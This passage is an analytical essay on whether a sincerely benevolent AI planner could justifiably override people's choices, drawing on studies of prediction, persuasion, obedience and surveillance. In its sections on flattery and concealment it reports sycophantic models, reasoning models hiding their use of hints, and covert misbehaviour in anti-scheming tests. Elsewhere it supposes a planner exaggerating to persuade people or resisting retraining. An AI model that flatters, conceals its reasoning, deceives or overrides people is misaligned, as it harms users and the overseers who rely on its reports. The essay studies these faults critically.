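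To measure how well AI can predict individuals, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then asked a language model to answer a long social survey as each person would (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The model gave the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model did 85% as well as they did. A model given only basic facts, such as age, sex and race, reached 71% on the same scale, so the interview added 14 percentage points.

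A larger test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025) by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, was less encouraging. The researchers built "digital twins" of Americans who had already answered several hundred questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, no better than models given only demographic facts. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, though it was higher with the detailed personal data than without.

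The two figures for the twins are compatible because people are often alike. If three-quarters of diners choose the chicken, a waiter who always guesses chicken is right 75% of the time without knowing who wants the fish. A compulsory chicken menu would harm the diners who want fish, so a planner needs to predict how people differ, and the twins did this poorly. Newer models would probably do better, but only up to a limit, because nobody can reliably predict answers that the same person would change within a fortnight.

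Even perfect predictions of people's choices would show the planner only what they would do without intervention. To improve on those choices, the planner would still have to solve Rizzo and Whitman's problem of telling mistakes from true preferences. The planner would learn more by explaining the facts to people, letting them choose, and asking them later whether the AI's advice would have been better. But their answers would be a weak guide for choices that change what people want.

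An override also cuts off this kind of evidence. When people are free to refuse a Choice Engine's advice, its designers can tell that something is wrong if many people refuse. Once the advice is compulsory, the system can no longer observe what people would have chosen, and its data on what they want dates from before the rule. The planner could exempt a few people at random and learn from their choices, but the longer the rule lasted, the more those choices would reflect a world the planner had already changed.

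## Would a sincerely benevolent AI planner still do harm by compelling people?

Even an AI planner that overcame those problems and could predict how a rule would affect each person might serve the wrong interests, rationalise a conclusion it favoured, or do harm simply by compelling people. There is some reason to hope that AI would have better motives than human rulers, since it has no career to protect and did not evolve to want power.

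### Corrupted judgement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, set out this hope in a 2008 blog post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to exploit power once they have it. People do this without planning to, because their ancestors left more descendants by behaving that way. So if someone thinks that seizing power would be best for everybody, that is poor evidence that it would be.

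Yudkowsky compares such a person to a program "running on corrupted hardware". Thinking harder doesn't help the person much, because he has to think with the same brain. He therefore needs a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so really would benefit the tribe. A rule that forbade only the cases where the benefit was illusory would fail, because everyone would insist that the benefit was real in his own case.

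An invented example shows why such a rule can make sense. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 chances to override people for their own good, and only 10 of these overrides would help. All 10 look good to him, but because of his bias, so do 190 of the other 990. Only 5% of the overrides that look good to him would therefore help. Unless each good one helps at least 19 times as much as each bad one harms, he should leave people alone every time. If a mind also recognized the 10 good overrides but misjudged only 1 of the 990, then 10 of the 11 that looked good to it would help, and the same rule would mostly stop it from helping.

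Yudkowsky also concludes that a mind without the bias wouldn't need the rule, because the rule is about consequences. If a well-designed "Friendly AI" pushed one person in front of a train to save five, and there was no third option, he wouldn't take that as a sign that something had gone wrong. He argues that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that wouldn't appear spontaneously in such an AI's code. Minds that exaggerated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule to keep them from refusing even to breathe.

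This argument explains why Mill's ban on paternalism might be right for human governments even if freedom had no value of its own. But it assumes that the AI is well calibrated, and an AI without ambition could still be poorly calibrated. In the example, the reason the ruler gets 190 cases wrong makes no difference. Today's language models learn from text written by people, including people who made excuses for seizing power, and developers then train them partly to win approval. The models could pick up a bias from the text or the training without having evolved one. Yudkowsky was also describing a machine that nobody had built, and he has since argued, in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, that nobody knows how to build one safely.

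He adds that a single AI living among humans would have to consider whether they might follow its example. If it correctly overrode people's choices, a minister could claim the same right and use it mistakenly.

### Flattery, concealment and convenient reasoning

Current models already show something like the faults of human advisers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers higher and trusted them more, so a company that trains on ratings has a reason to keep the flattery.

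In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) still count sycophancy among the ways a model can pass its safety checks but serve people badly. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, though they rely mostly on older studies for this point.

Flattery could make an AI planner too timid if citizens rate it, because it may tell them that their bad habits are fine. If ministers rate it, flattery could make it too forceful, because it may endorse their bad plans, as Prendergast's yes-men did.

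Models can also leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. This is stronger evidence that models' explanations are unreliable than that models are ideological. The omissions resemble the behavior of an ideologue who finds arguments for what he already believes, but a model may leave out a reason without having any commitment to defend.

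In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested AI models for covert misbehaviour, such as withholding relevant information. Training against this behaviour cut its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which by itself made it behave better, so the true improvement was probably smaller.

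All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may be more honest. The studies are useful mainly because they find familiar faults in systems that have no salary or rank to gain.

### The people behind the planner

Even if an AI's motives and reasoning are faultless, other people still train it, own it and send it reports. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that when an AI's built-in limits coerce someone, the main coercer is whoever chose the limits. If a self-driving car won't exceed a certain speed, for example, the car is only the means of coercion.

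*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) offers a way to describe how their interests could shape the AI's goal. It measures the gap between what a delegate aims at and what is good for the person it acts for. When one delegate appoints another, the final gap is the sum of the gaps added at each step. Suppose a compulsory diet would leave a citizen 5 units worse off. The health ministry wants lower hospital bills and values the diet at +3. It hires a company that also sells the approved meals, and the company gives the AI a goal that values the diet at +7. An AI that faithfully pursues this goal will impose the diet. The ministry added 8 to the gap, the company added 4, and the AI added nothing.

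An AI that cared about the citizen would refuse, but then the company would have a reason to retrain it. The planner would stay benevolent only as long as the company tolerated it. Preventing the company from changing the planner would protect its benevolence, but then nobody could correct the planner if its values turned out to be wrong.

Outside interests would also try to mislead it. Glaeser's point that it costs less to mislead one official than millions of customers applies even more to a single AI that decides for a whole country. A firm that could get hold of a copy of the AI might test a thousand versions of a report on it and submit whichever one the copy believed, whereas Prendergast's inspector had to rely on gossip.

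One remedy is to let the people affected choose the planner's goals. *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2023) describes an experiment by Raphael Koster and colleagues, who trained an AI to design rules that people would vote for. A majority of players voted for its way of sharing the proceeds of an investment game. This is encouraging, but a majority can still impose its tastes on a minority. Steingrüber and Baum add that whatever everyone can accept may be too limited to govern an AI, and that somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone can vote.

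### Why people might resist a planner that means well

People can't see an AI planner's motives, and a malicious planner would make the same promises as a kind one. Suppose a citizen gains 5 from an override if the planner is benevolent and loses 100 if it isn't. He should accept only if he is more than about 95% sure that it is benevolent. Someone who is 90% sure would be right to resist, given what he knows. Proving that the policy is sound for other people wouldn't settle the matter, because he doubts the planner. A more capable planner could also do more harm if it were malicious, so he may need to be surer of its motives as it improves.

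In one recent experiment, however, people obeyed a machine as readily as a person. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants kept whatever was left when they pressed a button. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another participant on the same survey platform had chosen it.

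It made almost no difference whether the rule came from ChatGPT, which 64.3% obeyed, or from the human, whom 63.9% obeyed. Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey the human more, but their data rule out all but a small difference in either direction. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user, scoring it 3.9 out of 11 compared with 5.7, but they trusted the two about equally, and not very much. They seem to have obeyed mainly because they thought people should follow rules and expected others to follow them. They also said they would obey more if more people disapproved of breaking the rule.

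This shows that people can obey a machine they don't much trust, at least in small matters. It is little evidence about resentment, since a person may obey a rule and hate it. A rule about coins also restricts people far less than a rule about where to live.

Other studies have found mixed reactions to machines in authority. In an online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), over 60% of participants wanted an algorithm rather than a human to decide how to redistribute money, but they viewed the humans' decisions more favourably. People may therefore welcome an AI planner and still dislike its decisions. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one experiment in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and another in which they protested more when a robot, rather than a human,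 kept them at a tedious task. In a third, people followed whichever partner had authority, human or robot.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* explains that people who only imagine having an algorithm as a boss are usually more negative about it than people who already have one. The institute's researchers hired 504 online workers and gave some of them algorithmic managers. These workers were no less committed than the others and thought their managers no less fair, but they weren't more motivated. This suggests that surveys about hypothetical AI rulers exaggerate how much people would resist them. However, unlike citizens, online workers can quit at any moment.

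An AI planner might also give less offence than a human one. In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, a minimum that no principal had chosen gave less offence than one that a principal had. Raveendhran and Fast (2021, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*) found in five experiments that people accepted tracking at work more readily from technology alone than from humans, because they worried less about being judged.

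But an AI planner that only matches or slightly beats human rulers hasn't achieved much. If people resent a rule from an AI as much as the same rule from a ministry, then *c*, the harm that compulsion does under a sound plan, hasn't fallen. Even Germans who trusted the government disliked compulsory limits on meat and heating, so a more trustworthy planner might not help.

### Ending resistance by persuasion or surveillance

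An AI might talk people out of resisting rather than put up with their resistance. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving money once is a much smaller step than giving up cigarettes or moving house, so these results don't show that an AI could talk most people into whatever it proposed.

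Persuasion isn't an override if people remain free to say no, and a planner that gives good reasons respects their judgement. But people can be persuaded of false things. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A benevolent planner might refuse to use such methods, or it might decide that a few exaggerations were worth the lives they saved, especially if it gave no weight to people's ability to decide for themselves.

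An experiment on moral dilemmas suggests that people respond differently to pressure from an AI than from a group of people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) measured the distance between participants' answers and a suggested answer, so a lower score means more conformity. The average was 1.12 when a group of people made the suggestion, 1.23 when an AI made it and gave reasons, and 1.56 when an AI gave no reasons. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance. But when the suggestion came from the group, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed sharply from the ones they wrote privately, compared with under 3% when it came from the AI that gave reasons.

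Many people apparently went along with the group in public but kept their own opinion. The AI may have convinced them, or they may have felt free to contradict it aloud. If it convinced them, that has a drawback as well as a benefit. People who have changed their minds may not notice that the plan was wrong, whereas people who comply but privately disagree can still say so later.

Suppose a planner wants to know whether a new diet suits a village of 100 people, and 4 still refuse it after the planner has argued for it. If 8 originally objected and the planner persuaded 4 of them, the diet is probably fine. If 40 objected and it persuaded 36, something may be badly wrong. The planner sees 4 refusals in both cases. It could avoid the problem by recording objections before it starts to argue, but people might stop objecting once they learned that every objection led to an hour of highly skilled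 persuasion.

A planner could do without the information it gets from people's refusals only if it knew that it never made mistakes, and refusals are one of the main ways to find that out.

Surveillance has a similar drawback. Tanzanian peasants limited the damage from resettlement by running away and stalling, which they could hardly have done under constant observation. In the earlier illustrative calculation, an override had a net benefit of 2 when the people who evaded it were those who knew it didn't suit them. If perfect monitoring forced them to comply, the override would have a net loss of 2, even if the monitoring cost nothing and annoyed nobody.

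A benevolent AI planner that compelled people would probably still annoy them. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed European online workers in three waves to study when they complied with monitoring, changed it or resisted it. The researchers concluded that algorithmic surveillance undermines trust and perceived fairness, particularly when workers are judged on data without context. Raveendhran and Fast's more favourable result doesn't contradict this, because people can prefer a machine's surveillance to a manager's and still prefer neither.

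### Would such a planner coerce anyone?

A defender of AI planning could reply that a wise and benevolent planner would foresee all this and compel people only when the benefit outweighed all the harm, including resentment, lost trust and lost information. It could then impose a harmful rule only by misjudging the benefit or the harm, which would be a failure of knowledge. The coercion diagnosis would therefore be a special case of the knowledge diagnosis.

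The same argument implies that a sincerely benevolent AI planner would rarely coerce people. In the earlier calculation, advice from a planner that never erred did better than its override if more than 40% of people followed the advice. A patient and persuasive AI that was usually right could probably get well over that share to follow its advice on many subjects.

This argument is right about much of *c*. French doctors in Central Africa didn't know that their campaigns would reduce vaccination half a century later, and a planner that knew would have had a strong reason to act differently. A planner could also learn about resentment, evasion and the loss of people's own motives.

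But *c* also includes the loss of self-direction, and whether a planner counts that loss depends on its theory of welfare. Perrier proposes a welfare function that depends on a person's goods, his rights over his own choices, and the institutions around him. A planner whose theory left out those rights could know everything about them and still give them no weight, except when losing them made the person unhappy.

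Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and each treats an override that nobody resents differently.

| What makes a life go well | What the person loses | How a planner could avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experiences | Nothing, if he feels just as good | Keep him content |
| Getting what he wants | Something, if he wanted to decide | Let him decide, or change what he wants |
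| Several things, including self-direction | His say in his own life | Let him decide |

A planner that cared only about experiences would see nothing wrong with the tactful officials who chose a woman's job and husband for her, as long as she was happy. One that cared about satisfying wants would hesitate, but it could go ahead once it had persuaded her that she didn't want to choose. Perrier would object that satisfying a want someone else induced matters less than satisfying one a person formed herself. That seems right, but a planner would accept this objection only if it already cared about more than whether people got what they wanted.

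Someone who believes in moral facts could still call this a failure of knowledge, on the grounds that the first planner is ignorant of one. But no survey or experiment would supply that fact, so this ignorance is little like the kind Hayek described. The strict form of the ideology diagnosis doesn't fit either. The planner is more like Ambuehl and colleagues' volunteers, who imposed their own ideals. We could also define a benevolent planner as one that gives self-direction its proper weight. The argument would then succeed by definition, but we would have to settle the proper weight before we could say whether any planner was benevolent.

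A planner that is unsure which moral theory is right has some reason for restraint. Steingrüber and Baum describe a rule that weights each theory by how likely it is to be right. Suppose an override gains 3 in health and happiness but takes away self-direction, which is worth 10 if it matters for its own sake and nothing if it doesn't. A planner that sees a 40% chance that self-direction matters for its own sake would expect to gain 3 and lose 4, so it would leave people alone even though it thinks self-direction probably has no such value. The rule only works if the theories measure value on a common scale, which many philosophers doubt.

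A large enough benefit can outweigh the loss of self-direction, but it doesn't cancel the loss. If it did, the planner would have no reason to look for a gentler way to get the same result. Because the loss remains, the planner should always prefer the gentler way, and should keep looking for one after the rule is in force.

The losses may also grow with each override, which a planner could overlook if it considered each one separately. Suppose each override benefits a person by 3, but he loses 0.1 in self-direction from the first, 0.2 from the second, 0.3 from the third and so on, because he has fewer decisions left to make. After 30 overrides he is 43.5 better off in total, and the planner should stop. If it treats every override as though it were the first and imposes 100, he ends up 205 worse off. A careful planner could avoid this mistake, but only if it gave self-direction some weight.

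### Overrides that could still be justified

Mill allowed some overrides. He wrote that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. When the danger is uncertain, Mill thought people should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to reflect. A planner that stopped the man at the bridge would take away very little, since he would have asked to be stopped. But a planner that could speak to anyone at any moment would nearly always have time for a warning, so better technology would justify fewer overrides of this kind.

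The exception for people who can't reflect could itself be used to justify too much compulsion. A parent may stop a toddler from running into the road because she understands traffic and he doesn't. An AI that understood nearly everything better than nearly everyone could use the same reasoning to treat all adults as toddlers. To prevent this, the test has to be whether a person understands a choice well enough to make it, regardless of how much better someone else understands it.

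Compulsion is easier to justify when it protects people from each other. An AI could help the ten skippers in the earlier fishing example agree on a limit, perhaps by collecting promises that took effect only when all ten had signed. One skipper could still refuse to sign until he got better terms, and the others might reasonably vote to bind him too. Requiring vaccination against a dangerous epidemic is similar, though a rule about people's bodies intrudes on them more than a rule about their catch.

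Some restrictions don't override people's choices. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises an AI to hold him to his own long-term goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else sets the goals. Steingrüber and Baum argue similarly that an assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce its user if he can easily buy it himself or switch to another assistant. The refusal would be coercive if that assistant became the only practical way to shop. A planner could therefore turn guidance into compulsion by driving out its rivals, even if its rules stayed the same.

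The hardest cases involve adults who understand a serious risk to themselves and accept it. Suppose a planner knows that a smoker will probably die fifteen years early and regret not quitting. A ban could be justified if fifteen years of life matter more than his freedom to choose, though someone who gives self-direction more weight could reasonably disagree. The planner might do nearly as well by banning cigarettes but licensing anyone who still wanted them after hearing a forecast of their own health. This would save fewer lives than a complete ban, but the planner would learn from the licences how many people had understood the risk and still wanted to smoke.
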